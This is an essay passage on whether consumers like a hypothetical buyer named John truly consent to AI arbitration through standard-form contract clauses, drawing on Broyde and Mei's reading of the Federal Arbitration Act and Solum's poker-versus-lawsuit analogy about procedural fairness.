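Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, argue that parties in the United States can already choose an AI arbitrator by contract under the Federal Arbitration Act, the statute that makes arbitration agreements enforceable. They reason that parties can set their own standards of fairness, so an AI arbitrator doesn't have to count as a person if both sides agree to use it. This is an interpretation of one country's statute, and it doesn't settle whether such an agreement is fair.

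The argument has a moral premise, that people may choose how to settle their own disputes even in ways others would dislike, and an empirical one, that they know what they are choosing and could have chosen something else. Both seem reasonable when a builder and a supplier, each with a lawyer, agree to have an AI draft the award in a dispute over invoices. If they are content, the results of a public survey seem no reason to stop them.

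John's agreement is much weaker. Solum compares two people who lose $10,000, one at poker and one in a lawsuit. The poker player chose the game, so he can't complain that poker itself is unfair, but a defendant forced into court can ask whether the rules were fair. John is somewhere between them. Nobody made him buy the camera, but he accepted the arbitration clause as part of the purchase, before any dispute arose, and may never have read it. If other shops use the same clause, he couldn't have avoided it by buying elsewhere.

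The shop also knew much more than he did. It wrote the clause, and because it expects many such disputes, it has a reason to find out which AI arbitrator refuses the most refunds. A defender of standard terms could reply that cheap arbitration keeps prices down for everyone. That depends on whether shops pass on the savings. Even if they do, it is still unclear whether clicking "buy" should be enough to give up a human decision.

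But if John's click wasn't real consent to an AI arbitrator, it wasn't real consent to a human one either. A human might be closer to what he expected, since someone who accepts a clause that says only "arbitration" probably pictures a person. A shop that quietly substituted an AI would therefore have an even weaker claim to his agreement than one that named the AI openly.

The shop might argue that John would have agreed if asked, because the AI is accurate overall. Solum rejects a similar argument about courts. A reasonable person might also have demanded a proper chance to take part and a sensible balance between costs and benefits, and a procedure that is accurate overall may be worse than the alternatives for cases like theirs.

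It would be better to ask John. Once the dispute has arisen, the shop could tell him how often the AI and human arbitrators each rule for customers, then let him choose between an AI decision tomorrow and a human one next month at the same price. If he chose the AI, other people's belief that humans are fairer would be a poor reason to overrule him. But if the human cost him $500 more, he might choose the AI only because he couldn't afford the human.
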